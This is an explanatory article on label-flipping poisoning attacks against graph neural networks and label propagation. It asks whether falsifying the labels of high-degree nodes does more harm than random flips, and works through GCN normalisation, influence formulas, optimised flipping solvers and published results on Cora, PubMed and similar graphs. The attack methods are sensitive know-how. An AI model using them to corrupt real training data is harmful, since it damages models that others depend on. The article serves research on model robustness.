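# Flipping the labels of high-degree nodes to poison graph neural networks

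## Graphs, labels and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). Researchers most often use it for node classification, in which people have sorted a few of the nodes into classes and the model has to sort the rest. The model depends heavily on those known classes, or labels, so an attacker who can falsify some of them can spoil the model without changing anything else. One simple attack is to falsify the labels of the nodes with the most edges, in the expectation that errors there will spread furthest. Whether they do depends on how labels enter the model. A study's answer also depends, less obviously, on what "flipping 10% of the labels" means in that study.

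### Sorting papers by their citations

Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), now the standard model, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They tested it on Cora, a collection of 2,708 research papers, treating each paper as a node and each citation as an undirected edge. Each paper has a list of 1,433 numbers recording which words occur in it (its features) and belongs to one of seven subjects (its class).

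The model received the features and citations of every paper. It received the subjects of only 140 papers, the training nodes, which were 20 from each class and about 5% of the collection. Kipf and Welling used another 500 papers with known subjects, the validation nodes, to choose settings such as the size of the network and to decide when to stop training. They then measured how often the finished model predicted the right subject on a further 1,000 papers, the test nodes. The test papers are in the graph during training, along with their words and citations, and only their labels are hidden.

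The degree of a node is the number of edges it has, so a Cora paper that cites two others in the collection and is cited by three more has degree five. *Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez, 2020) reports an average degree of 3.90 for Cora. This average can mislead, because many real graphs contain many nodes with few edges and a few hubs with very many. The attack is appealing because a handful of hubs can connect to a large part of the graph.

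Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. Papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so citations help a model predict a paper's subject. One measure of homophily is the share of all edges that join two nodes of the same class. *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) reports values of 0.80 to 0.84 on three citation graphs. Another measure takes the share of each node's neighbours that belong to its own class and averages it over the nodes. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.067 on this measure for Texas, a small graph of web pages, which means that on average about 7% of a page's neighbours share its class. When a label is false, homophily lets it mislead the model about similar nodes nearby, but the correct labels nearby also counteract it.

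### How a GCN combines neighbours

Graph neural networks work by message passing. Every node starts with its features as its vector. In each round it gathers the vectors of its neighbours, combines them, and uses the result to update its own. After two rounds a node's vector holds information from nodes up to two edges away. One GCN layer performs one such round:

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W)$$

Here $H$ is a table whose rows are the nodes' current vectors, and $H'$ is the updated table. $W$ is a matrix of weights that all nodes share, and training adjusts these weights. Multiplying by $W$ makes each entry of a node's new vector a weighted sum of the old entries. The function $\sigma$ makes the calculation nonlinear; Kipf and Welling used one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

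The normalised adjacency matrix, $\hat{A}$, controls the message passing. It is built from a square table $A$ that has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding a 1 for each node paired with itself lets the node keep some of its own vector. Dividing the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their degrees, then gives $\hat{A}$.

Plain averaging would divide by $d_i+1$ alone, giving node $i$ equal parts of itself and each neighbour. For hubs the difference is large. Suppose a paper of degree 3 cites a famous one of degree 99. With plain averaging, the famous paper makes up a quarter of the small paper's new vector. In a GCN its weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \times 100}$, or 0.05. If all 99 neighbours of the hub have degree 3, its weights on them add up to about 25 with plain averaging and about 5 in a GCN. For an ordinary node of degree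 3 whose neighbours also have degree 3, the total is 0.75 with either method. The hub's total is therefore about 7 times the ordinary node's in a GCN, compared with 33 times under plain averaging. Some papers leave out this distinction. For example, *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) writes the GCN as a plain mean over a node and its neighbours.

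Kipf and Welling stacked two layers and turned each node's final vector into a probability for every class. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached an accuracy of 0.798, compared with 0.559 for a two-layer network that ignored the edges.

Labels are used only during training, not in the formula above. Training compares the predicted probabilities with the known classes, at the labelled nodes only, and adjusts $W$ to reduce the mismatch. A GCN passes features along its edges, whereas label propagation, an older method with no neural network, passes the labels themselves. A wrong label on a hub therefore doesn't literally spread to its neighbours in a GCN, though something similar may happen through the weights.

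### What it means to flip a label

To flip a label is to replace a node's recorded class with a wrong one. The attacker leaves the paper's text and citations unchanged. Lingam and colleagues formalise the attack with a budget that lets the attacker change the labels of at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labelled nodes. The attacker's goal is to make a model later trained on the result perform as badly as possible on the test nodes.

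Most research on attacks against graph neural networks is about attackers who change edges or features rather than labels. In a citation graph, an attacker might invent or remove references, which adds or deletes edges, or rewrite an abstract, which alters features. An attacker can make these changes before training, which is called poisoning, or edit the input of a trained model to cause a wrong prediction, which is called evasion. Flipping labels works against a GCN only as poisoning, because a trained GCN doesn't use its training labels to make predictions.

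Lingam and colleagues name three groups who could falsify labels: crowd workers paid to label data, members of a federated system (in which several parties train one model together), and people who tamper with web pages that a developer later scrapes. *NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that on social networks the labels often come from the users themselves. False labels are also hard to catch, because nobody can see at a glance that a node has the wrong class, the way anyone can see that a photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog".

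An attacker needs only the list of edges to find the high-degree nodes, but getting access to their labels is harder. A crowd worker can falsify only the labels of the items they are assigned, which may include no high-degree nodes. Someone who edits public pages has more choice over which nodes to target.

### Accidents, noise and deliberate flips

Some labels are wrong even without an attacker. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) lists faulty devices and missing information among the causes, and the standard test graphs also contain wrong labels. Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *GraphCleaner*, found that at least 6.91% of PubMed, a citation graph of papers about diabetes, is mislabelled or ambiguous. One paper on children with insulin-dependent (type 1) diabetes was labelled "type 2". Removing the doubtful nodes raised a model's measured accuracy from 86.71%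 to 89.11%. The "clean" results that researchers compare attacks against therefore already contain some error.

To study label noise in a controlled way, researchers usually add it artificially. Under uniform noise, each label has a probability $\epsilon$ of changing, and every wrong class is equally likely, so with $c$ classes each receives $\epsilon/(c-1)$. At 30% noise on Cora's seven classes, that is 5% for each wrong class. Pairwise noise sends the whole 30% to a single partner class. Wang and colleagues found pairwise noise more harmful, probably because scattered errors partly cancel out, while a model can learn errors that all favor one class as a pattern. Above 50% pairwise noise, more nodes in a class have the partner's label than the correct one. Kim and colleagues saw the effect of this on a graph of children's books, where 57.5% pairwise noise cut accuracy from 49.6% to 12.0%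 and the same amount of uniform noise lowered it by less than two points.

In both schemes the chance of an error depends only on the node's class. Real mistakes also depend on the node itself, and Kim and colleagues built several kinds of noise that reflect this. In one, a node is more likely to be mislabelled when more of its neighbourhood belongs to other classes, and its wrong label tends to be the most common class around it. Another does the same with features, and a third uses a trained model's uncertainty. For a fourth, they had a language model label the nodes and kept its mistakes, such as filing an introduction to Islam under "Middle East" when the correct category was "World". They then gave Cora-ML, a relative of Cora, the same share of wrong labels (30.6% of nodes) with each kind of noise and trained GraphSAGE on it, a graph neural network that treats a node's own vector separately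 from those of its neighbours. Accuracy was 87.0% with clean labels, 80.2% under the noise based on surroundings, 73.6% under uniform noise, 70.3% with the language model's mistakes and 66.5% under pairwise noise. The same number of wrong labels can therefore lower accuracy by about 7 points or about 20, depending on which nodes are mislabelled and which classes replace the true ones.

An attacker chooses which nodes to mislabel and which wrong class to give each one. Optimised flipping searches for the flips that do most damage to a model or to a simpler stand-in for it. In the version of degree-targeted flipping that Lingam and colleagues tested, the attacker takes the labelled nodes with the highest degree and gives each a wrong class at random. The control is random flipping, which also picks the nodes at random. Comparing the two is necessary to isolate the effect of degree, because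 wrong labels do harm on any node.

### Ten per cent of what?

Papers report the size of an attack as a flipping rate, but they calculate that rate from different totals. Lingam and colleagues use a share of the training labels. Their version of Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, including 140 training nodes, so a rate of 10% means 14 flips. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (Varun, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which studies attacks on models trained on data with added privacy noise, uses a share of all the nodes in the graph. On Cora-ML, 10% of all nodes would be 281, about twice the number of labels in the training set. Bissessur and colleagues flipped 28 labels in a 10% attack on Cora-ML, which fits 10% of the 280 labels in a training set and a validation set of 140 each.

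Flipping 281 labels takes the attacker about twenty times the effort of flipping 14, but may do much the same damage to training. If the training nodes are a random sample of the graph, about 14 of the 281 flips will land on them, and most of the other 267 will change labels that the model never uses. It matters more whether the flips also reach the labels the experimenter uses for scoring, because a perfect model would score 90% if 10% of the test labels were wrong.

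An attack measured as a percentage may also involve very few labels. PubMed has 19,717 nodes, but its usual training set has only 60, so a 5% attack flips three labels. On ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph with 90,941 training nodes, a 5% attack flips more than 4,500.

### The graphs

Eight graphs supply most of the evidence on degree-targeted flipping.

| Graph | Kind | Nodes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
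| Cora | Citations | 2,708 | 7 |
| Cora-ML | Citations | 2,810 | 7 |
| Citeseer | Citations | 2,110 or 3,327 | 6 |
| PubMed | Citations | 19,717 | 3 |
| CoraFull | Citations | 18,800 | 70 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Citations | 169,343 | 40 |
| Facebook | Social: pages and mutual likes | 22,470 | 4 |
| LastFM | Social: users and friendships | 7,083 | 10 |

The counts vary somewhat between studies. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2017), in *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs*, extracted Cora-ML, with 2,995 papers, and CoraFull, with 19,793, from one collection. Lingam and colleagues have slightly fewer papers in each dataset, probably because they kept only the largest connected component, and they use the smaller of the two Citeseer versions in the table.

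In the Facebook graph, the nodes are verified pages, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists the classes as politicians, government organisations, television shows and companies. In LastFM, the nodes are Asian users of a music service, and the class is the user's home country; Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez kept only the ten largest classes. Both graphs are denser than the small citation graphs, with an average degree of 15.21 in Facebook and 7.29 in LastFM, against 4.50 in PubMed. The average degree of ogbn-arxiv, given as 13.7 in the *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), is close to Facebook's.

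## Label propagation, where a wrong label travels along the edges

In label propagation, unlike in a GCN, a wrong label on a high-degree node spreads to its neighbours, so no method is better suited to an attack on such nodes. But a node's degree is only a rough guide to how much harm its label can do.

### Filling in the missing labels

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003) introduced the standard version in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. Take two classes, written as +1 and −1. Every node has a score, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. Labelled nodes keep their labels as scores. For the other nodes, the method chooses the scores that vary least across edges, by minimising

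$$E(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the score of node $i$ and $S_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between $i$ and $j$. In a citation graph the weight is 1 where there is an edge and 0 elsewhere. Other graphs can have weights in between, and a heavier edge makes a disagreement more costly.

At the minimum, changing any single unlabelled score slightly makes no difference to $E$, so the derivative for each unlabelled node is zero:

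$$\sum_j S_{ij}(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j) = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \hat{y}_i = \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j S_{ij}\hat{y}_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, or the total weight of its edges if they have weights. Each unlabelled node's score is therefore the average of its neighbours' scores. Repeating this averaging while holding the labelled nodes fixed gives the scores and spreads the labels outwards step by step.

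There is also a direct formula. Let $u$ stand for the unlabelled nodes and $l$ for the labelled ones. Splitting each node's neighbours into these two groups turns the averaging rule into $D_{uu}\hat{y}_u = S_{uu}\hat{y}_u + S_{ul}y_l$, which rearranges to

$$\hat{y}_u = (D_{uu} - S_{uu})^{-1}S_{ul}\,y_l$$

The diagonal matrix $D_{uu}$ holds the degrees of the unlabelled nodes, counting their edges to labelled ones. $S_{uu}$ holds the weights of the edges between unlabelled nodes, and $S_{ul}$ holds the weights of their edges to labelled nodes. The inverse exists as long as every unlabelled node has a path to a labelled one.

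Let $K$ be the whole matrix in front of $y_l$. It has a row for each unlabelled node and a column for each labelled node, and the entry $K_{ij}$ is the weight of label $j$ in the score of node $i$. The weights in each row are nonnegative and sum to 1. Column $j$ shows how much each unlabelled node depends on label $j$, which we call the label's "reach" below. Flipping label $j$ moves the score of node $i$ by $2K_{ij}$ towards the wrong class, and changes the prediction only if the score was less than $2K_{ij}$ from zero.

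Zhu and colleagues also describe the weights in terms of a random walk that starts at node $i$ and moves to a random neighbour at each step until it reaches a labelled node. $K_{ij}$ is the probability that this node is $j$. Because the walk stops at the first labelled node it reaches, a wrong label can't spread past another labelled node. If all of a hub's neighbours are labelled, a wrong label on the hub doesn't affect any other node.

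The neighbours of a mislabelled node cannot correct it either, because its score is fixed. Zhu and colleagues assume the labels contain no errors. If labels may be wrong, they suggest attaching an extra node to each labelled node and moving the label there. The original node's score then becomes a compromise between its recorded label and its neighbours' scores.

### What a flip can reach

Suppose a labelled node has eight unlabelled neighbours, which have no other edges, and every node truly belongs to class +1. Label propagation gives each neighbour that node's label, so flipping the label changes all eight predictions. If each neighbour is also connected to one correctly labelled node, its score after the flip is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0, a tie. With two correctly labelled nodes beside the wrong one, the average is one third and every prediction stays right.

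| Correct labels next to each neighbour | Weight of the hub's label | Score after the flip | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 8 ties |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The hub has degree eight in every row. The damage depends on how many nodes have no better source than its label, and degree is only a proxy for that number. Ranking nodes by degree can also miss a dangerous one. For example, a labelled node might have only one edge, to an unlabelled node whose 19 other neighbours are unlabelled and have no other edges. Flipping the label of this degree-one node changes 20 predictions, but an attacker who ranks by degree would try the hub first.

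The effect of one flip can also depend on another. Suppose the eight neighbours in the last row all share the same three labelled nodes. Flipping any one of the three changes no predictions, since the other two outvote it, but flipping two changes all eight. An attacker who judges each label separately, by its node's degree or by testing the flip, would see no reason to make the first flip.

### Searching for the worst flips

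Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) tried to find the most damaging flips by computation, in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*. Their graphs are not citation or social networks. They started from ordinary datasets, such as images of digits, and joined every pair of items with an edge of weight

$$S_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2)$$

where $x_i$ is the list of features of item $i$. The weight is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they become less alike, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Every node in such a graph has the same number of edges, so a high-degree node can only be one whose edges have a large total weight. It is an item that closely resembles many others, which isn't quite the same thing as a famous paper.

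For two classes, the attacker picks a list $\delta$ with one entry per label, −1 to flip it and +1 to leave it alone, and may flip at most $c_{\max}$ labels. The goal is to maximise

$$\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \operatorname{sign}\big(K(y_l \odot \delta)\big) - y_u \right\rVert^2$$

where $y_l \odot \delta$ is the list of labels after the flips and $y_u$ holds the true classes of the unlabelled nodes. A correct prediction adds nothing to this total and a wrong one adds 2, so the attacker is simply counting errors. Trying every combination is hopeless for larger problems: there are about $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 labels out of 1,000.

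Liu, Si and colleagues compared two shortcuts. The greedy solver tries each remaining flip, keeps the one that causes the most errors, and repeats until the budget runs out. It would fail on the three shared labels above. The probabilistic solver gives every label a probability of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together to raise the expected number of errors. It replaces the sign function with a smooth curve so that it can make these adjustments gradually. It then flips the labels with the highest probabilities. In a test with 1,000 labels on rcv1, a two-class collection of news articles, the greedy solver often got stuck at larger budgets and the probabilistic solver caused more errors.

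Their most striking result is on mnist17, the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. According to the abstract, flipping two of the 50 training labels (4%) was enough to raise the error to about 50%, no better than guessing. The results section instead reports accuracy falling from 98.46% to 50% after three flips. On rcv1 with 1,000 labels, it took about 30 flips (3%) to reach the same error. On all the datasets, models with more labels were harder to poison, as the worked example would suggest, because nodes then have more correct labels to draw on.

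The attacker doesn't need to know the true classes of the unlabelled items. When Liu, Si and colleagues replaced those classes with label propagation's predictions from clean labels, the solver chose the same flips on both classification tasks, except when it could flip only one label on rcv1.

They also attacked two regression tasks, in which labels are numbers and the attacker can change all of them slightly. If the attacker relies on predicted values, linear algebra gives the best attack exactly. This attack changes the labels in the direction that $K$ stretches the most. With true values the problem is harder, but their solver provably finds the best attack. On the cadata dataset, a change of length 3 to a label vector of length 37.36 raised the typical error from 0.2 to 0.3.

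### Degree as a baseline

Liu, Si and colleagues also ran an early test of degree-targeted flipping in their 2019 paper. They compared their attack with three simpler ones, which targeted nodes at random, by degree, or by PageRank, a score that is high for nodes linked to by other high-scoring nodes. In the regression tasks, the degree attack changed every label in proportion to its node's degree and used the gradient of the error to decide whether to raise or lower it.

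Liu, Si and colleagues write that accuracy "does not decline much" under the three simple attacks, on mnist17 and rcv1 as well as on the regression tasks. They plot the results for each dataset without giving numbers, and in the text they compare the simple attacks only with their own attack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that computed flips do more harm than degree-targeted ones on similarity graphs, but it doesn't show whether targeting high-degree nodes does more harm than flipping labels at random.

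Ignoring class is probably one weakness of the degree attack. If one flip changes a label from 1 to 7 and the next changes a label from 7 to 1, the two push many scores in opposite directions and partly cancel. A solver that counts errors can avoid this cancellation.

### When labels are very scarce

It is surprising that two labels can undo a model that was right 98% of the time. Part of the explanation may be how few labels there were: 50 among 26,014 images, or about 0.2%. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020) studied this situation in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*. When labels are very rare, a random walk wanders for so long before it meets one that its starting point hardly matters. It then ends at each labelled node with a probability proportional to that node's degree, so every unlabelled node gets roughly the same score:

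$$\hat{y}_i \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in l} d_j y_j}{\sum_{j \in l} d_j}$$

In this extreme case, a labelled node with twice the degree has twice the influence everywhere. The scores are nearly equal across the graph, except for sharp spikes around the labelled nodes. Calder and colleagues proved when this happens for points scattered at random and joined when they lie within a distance of about $\varepsilon$. The scores flatten out if the share of labelled points is far below $\varepsilon^2$, and if it is far above $\varepsilon^2$, labels act locally, as they should. Label propagation works very well with a moderate number of labels, according to *Poisson Learning* (2020), but with very few it can put most of the data in one class.

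Nearly flat scores would make a model fragile. Suppose the 50 labels are 25 of each class, on nodes of equal degree. The average label is then 0, and small differences around 0 separate the 1s from the 7s. Flipping two labels from +1 to −1 moves the average to −0.08. If the differences are smaller than 0.08, every image gets a negative score and about half the predictions are wrong, which matches the result on mnist17. But this can't be the full explanation, because two random flips would hit the same class about half the time and should then do similar damage, yet Liu, Si and colleagues saw little decline from random flips.

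If a shift in the average does cause the damage, there may be a simple remedy. When Zhu and colleagues used label propagation to tell 1s from 2s, the scores were so skewed that it classified most images as 1s, even with clean labels. They then rescaled each class's scores to match the expected class proportions, and accuracy improved significantly. Liu, Si and colleagues attacked the plain version, which classifies by the sign of the score, so their results don't show how well the rescaled version would resist the attack.

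### Measuring reach instead of degree

An attacker can also count the nodes that rely on each label. Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2020) did this in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, again on similarity graphs with two classes. For each unlabelled node, they checked whether a single label held more than half of the total weight of the node's direct edges to labelled nodes. A label's "major influence range" is the number of unlabelled nodes it dominates in this way. In the worked example, the hub's range is eight at first and falls to zero once each of its neighbours has an edge to at least one other labelled node.

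To test the measure, they flipped one label at a time and compared the resulting error with the label's range. They then flipped the labels with the largest ranges, and ran the two solvers of Liu, Si and colleagues with the same budget. The table gives their results with 5% of the items labelled and 10% of those labels flipped. The correlation is Pearson's, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

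| Dataset | Correlation of range with damage | Clean error | Largest ranges | Greedy solver | Probabilistic solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1 or 7) | 0.99 | 1.25% | 27.05% | 3.04% | 9.69% |
| CIFAR-10 (cat or ship) | 0.52 | 19.12% | 53.08% | 28.90% | 25.20% |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.73 | 11.66% | 29.39% | 28.62% | 28.72% |

The number of dependent nodes predicts the damage of a flip almost perfectly on the digits, but much less well on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The attack still did the most harm on CIFAR-10. The greedy solver's error on the digits was 3.04% whether it could flip 5% or 20% of the labels, which suggests that it soon reached a point where no single flip helped.

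A perfect solver could never do worse than this ranking, because it could choose the same flips. The gaps in the table therefore show how far both solvers were from the worst possible attack. They also make the two-flip result look less general, since the probabilistic solver flipped about 65 of 650 labels on a very similar digit task and caused less than 10% error. Here 5% of the images had labels, about 26 times the share in the earlier experiment, so the model's scores were probably much less flat than those described above.

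Franci and colleagues didn't test degree. Their results support reach as the quantity that matters, but they don't show how much less effective an attack would be if it used degree instead.

They did find that a second model, one that classifies from features alone, can undo much of the harm when the wrong labels are few and scattered. With 25% of the digits labelled and 5% of those labels flipped, label propagation got 17.47% of the unlabelled images wrong. They then trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on all of these labels, including the wrong ones, and it misclassified only 1.62% of new images. With 20% of the labels flipped, the protection mostly disappeared, and the error rates were 48.88% for label propagation and 33.71% for the random forest.

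### Using label propagation to attack neural models

*Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022) proposes that label propagation can also serve as a stand-in for a neural network that the attacker can't see. It builds on an earlier proof about "decoupled" GCNs, which apply a neural network to each node separately and then average over neighbours. Training such a model amounts to spreading the labels and then training the network on the result, with weights that change during training. An attacker who spoils the spreading step should therefore spoil the model too.

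The maximum gradient attack first uses label propagation to predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes. It then computes how strongly a small change to each known label would push the propagated labels away from those predictions. The attacker takes the labels with the strongest effect, up to the budget, and changes them all to the class with the highest number. Two rounds are usually enough. The victim then trains on the altered labels.

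The attack needs a matrix that describes how labels spread, and Liu, Huang and Yi tried three. The first applies the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix several times, and the second uses a form of PageRank. The third is the matrix $K$ from above, whose weights come from feature similarity, so it contains no information about the real edges.

They first tested the attack on label propagation, using rcv1, where it beat both the greedy and the probabilistic solver. They then attacked neural models on Cora-ML, Citeseer, PubMed and a co-author graph with 18,333 nodes, flipping up to 50% of the training labels on the citation graphs and up to 30% on the co-author graph. They report accuracy as curves, without exact numbers. The attack did more harm than random flips on the two models where they compared both. Against a GCN, it matched LafAK, an earlier attack that computes its flips from a simplified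 GCN. APPNP, a decoupled GCN that gathers information from a wider neighbourhood, was the most robust model they tested, while one with no nonlinear steps between its layers was more vulnerable.

All three matrices worked about equally well. An attacker who knew only the features and the training labels could choose flips as harmful as those of an attacker who knew the whole graph. This casts some doubt on the idea that connections make a label worth attacking, since an attacker without the edges can't look up a node's degree.

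The choice of class may explain the result better than the choice of nodes. Every version of the attack moved all its flipped labels into one class, and Liu, Huang and Yi changed LafAK to do the same before comparing it. As with pairwise noise, concentrating the errors in one class may have added to the harm. A fair control would flip the labels of randomly chosen nodes to that same class, but their random flips went to various classes. They also didn't test flipping the labels of high-degree nodes. Lingam and colleagues later found that the attack's advantage over random flips vanished on Cora-ML, at flipping rates of 5% and 15% of the training labels, once they tuned the GCN's settings.

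## The graph convolutional network, where a wrong label acts through the learned weights

Only features travel along the edges of a GCN, as Wang and Leskovec point out in *Unifying Graph Convolutional Neural Networks and Label Propagation* (2020). A wrong label on a hub therefore does not pass along its edges to its many neighbours, as it does in label propagation.

A wrong label affects a graph convolutional network through the training loss. Training adjusts the weights to fit the label, and every node in the graph uses those weights. The wrong label can therefore harm the prediction for a paper that has no path to the mislabelled one, which can't happen in label propagation. Whether a hub's label is worth flipping depends on how much the flip changes the weights and which predictions change as a result.

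### The influence of one label

This pull has a simple formula in a simplified GCN, though not in the full one. Removing the nonlinear function between the layers of Kipf and Welling's network merges its two sets of weights into a single matrix $\theta$, and the class scores become $\hat{A}^2X\theta$, where $X$ holds the nodes' original features. Each row of $\hat{X} = \hat{A}^2X$ holds a node's diffused features, which are its features after two rounds of mixing with its neighbours. Lingam and colleagues report that this linearised GCN performs about as well as the full one across datasets, which is why several attacks use it as a stand-in.

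Ridge regression is one way to train it. It picks the $\theta$ with the smallest squared error on the labelled nodes, plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared size of the weights. Let $\hat{X}_l$ hold the diffused features of the labelled nodes and $Y_l$ their labels, with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The solution is

$$\theta = (\hat{X}_l^T\hat{X}_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat{X}_l^T Y_l$$

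Multiplying by the diffused features $\hat{x}_i$ of any node $i$ gives its scores as a weighted sum of the training labels, in which label $j$ has the weight

$$M_{ij} = \hat{x}_i^T(\hat{X}_l^T\hat{X}_l + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat{x}_j$$

$M_{ij}$ is the influence of label $j$ on node $i$, and it plays the same role as $K_{ij}$ in label propagation. If an attacker changes label $j$ from class $a$ to class $b$, node $i$'s score for $a$ falls by $M_{ij}$ and its score for $b$ rises by the same amount. The effects of several flips on the scores add up, but a node's prediction changes only when a different class gets the highest score. Unlike $K_{ij}$, $M_{ij}$ can be negative, so a wrong label may push some nodes towards the correct class.

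Degree doesn't appear in the formula. Label $j$ acts only through $\hat{x}_j$, so two training nodes with the same diffused features have the same influence on every prediction, even if one has three edges and the other has 300.

When $\lambda$ is large, $M_{ij}$ is close to $\hat{x}_i^T\hat{x}_j/\lambda$, so it is high when the diffused features of the two nodes overlap strongly. Those features come partly from neighbours, so the edges still affect $M_{ij}$. If no two nodes share an original feature and each feature vector has length 1, the overlaps $\hat{x}_i^T\hat{x}_j$ are the entries of $\hat{A}^4$, and a label affects only nodes up to four edges away. In a citation graph, where papers on the same subject use the same words, a label can affect papers much further away.

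The common account is therefore partly right about where the damage goes. *How Graph Neural Networks Learn* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion for nonlinear models by following predictions during training. At each step, the prediction for an unlabelled node moves by a weighted sum of the current errors on the labelled nodes. Each error's weight measures how similarly the outputs for the two nodes respond to a small change in the model. Yang and colleagues found that these weights tend to line up with the graph's edges, both in theory for very wide networks and in numerical tests on real ones.

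They then built a method with no trainable weights, which repeatedly spreads the training errors along the edges. Its first step gives the same classifications as a version of label propagation. The method reached 70.06% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 71.74% for a graph neural network and 68.32% for label propagation. So a wrong label in a GCN may well do most of its harm to nearby nodes, but it does so through the weights, which the correct labels in the same region also affect.

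Real GCNs also use a different loss, so the ridge formula is only a guide for them. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* uses the more general influence function, which estimates how removing or replacing one training point would change the learned weights. This avoids retraining the model for every candidate, but it gives only a first-order approximation, whereas the ridge formula is exact for the ridge model.

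### Where degree comes back in

Degree can still matter if it changes the diffused features, and in a GCN it does. The following is a worked example, not a published result. Take a hub with 15 neighbours that have no other edges ("leaves"), give every node a single feature equal to 1, and apply one round of GCN message passing, with each node also keeping some of its own vector. The hub has degree 15 and each leaf has degree 1, so the new values are

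$$\text{hub: } \frac{1}{16} + \frac{15}{\sqrt{16\times 2}} \approx 2.71, \qquad \text{leaf: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 16}} \approx 0.68$$

The hub and the leaves all start with the feature 1, so plain averaging would leave every node at 1. Only the GCN's normalisation makes the hub's value differ from the leaves'.

With one feature, a label's influence is proportional to its node's diffused value, so the hub's label counts four times as much as a leaf's. Suppose all the nodes truly belong to class +1 and the attacker flips the hub's label to −1. Outweighing the hub then takes five correctly labelled leaves in a GCN, compared with two under plain averaging.

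The assumption that all features are equal is extreme, so we now assume the opposite, that every node has a feature no other node has. The table gives the overlap between an unlabelled leaf and each of two possible training nodes, the hub and another leaf. When $\lambda$ is large, these overlaps are proportional to influence.

| Features | Message passing | Hub's label | Another leaf's label | Ratio |
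|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | GCN | 1.84 | 0.46 | 4.0 |
| All the same | Plain averaging | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| All different | GCN | 0.099 | 0.031 | 3.2 |
| All different | Plain averaging | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the hub's label matters less than a leaf's. Each leaf's vector is half its own feature and half the hub's, so any two leaves have similar vectors, while the hub's vector is spread thinly over 16 features. Real features lie somewhere between the two extremes, and at both extremes the hub has more relative influence in the GCN than in a model that uses plain averages. Based on this example, degree-targeted flipping should have a larger advantage over random flipping in a GCN than in the plain-average model.

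A hub's label has more influence under GCN normalisation than under plain averaging, because the hub collects a larger total from its neighbours and so has a longer vector. This is the opposite of the earlier result for features, where a hub affects its neighbours more under plain averaging because it counts for a full share of the average at a neighbour with few edges.

A two-layer GCN combines neighbours twice. In the example with equal features, the second round brings the hub to 1.96 and the leaves to 0.82, a ratio of 2.4. With many rounds, the ratio approaches $\sqrt{16/2}$, or about 2.8. The example also has no nonlinear function, and a single star is not typical of most graphs.

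The most important limit of this example is probably that the hub's neighbours have low degree. If its 15 neighbours also had degree 15, each would contribute only 1/16, and the hub's total would be 1. The extra influence comes from having many neighbours with few edges. In a graph whose hubs mostly link to each other, ranking nodes by degree could miss the most influential labels.

### What studies of degree bias measured

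Most of the evidence on degree and training comes from research into why GCNs are less accurate on low-degree nodes. Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers on the problem and found eleven proposed explanations, some of them contradictory. Seven of the papers say that high-degree nodes influence training more because they have more links. Subramonian and colleagues note that authors often propose such explanations without testing them rigorously.

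*Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) is one of the seven. Tang and colleagues defined a node's influence score as how strongly its final vector responds to the features of the labelled nodes. They proved that in an untrained GCN this score grows with the square root of degree, if neighbourhoods are close to random. On Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and a graph from Reddit, the measured scores rose with degree, and they concluded that high-degree nodes have more impact on training. But the score doesn't include the labels, and it describes an untrained network. It supports the claim that hubs get larger vectors, which is only one part of the argument for flipping their labels.

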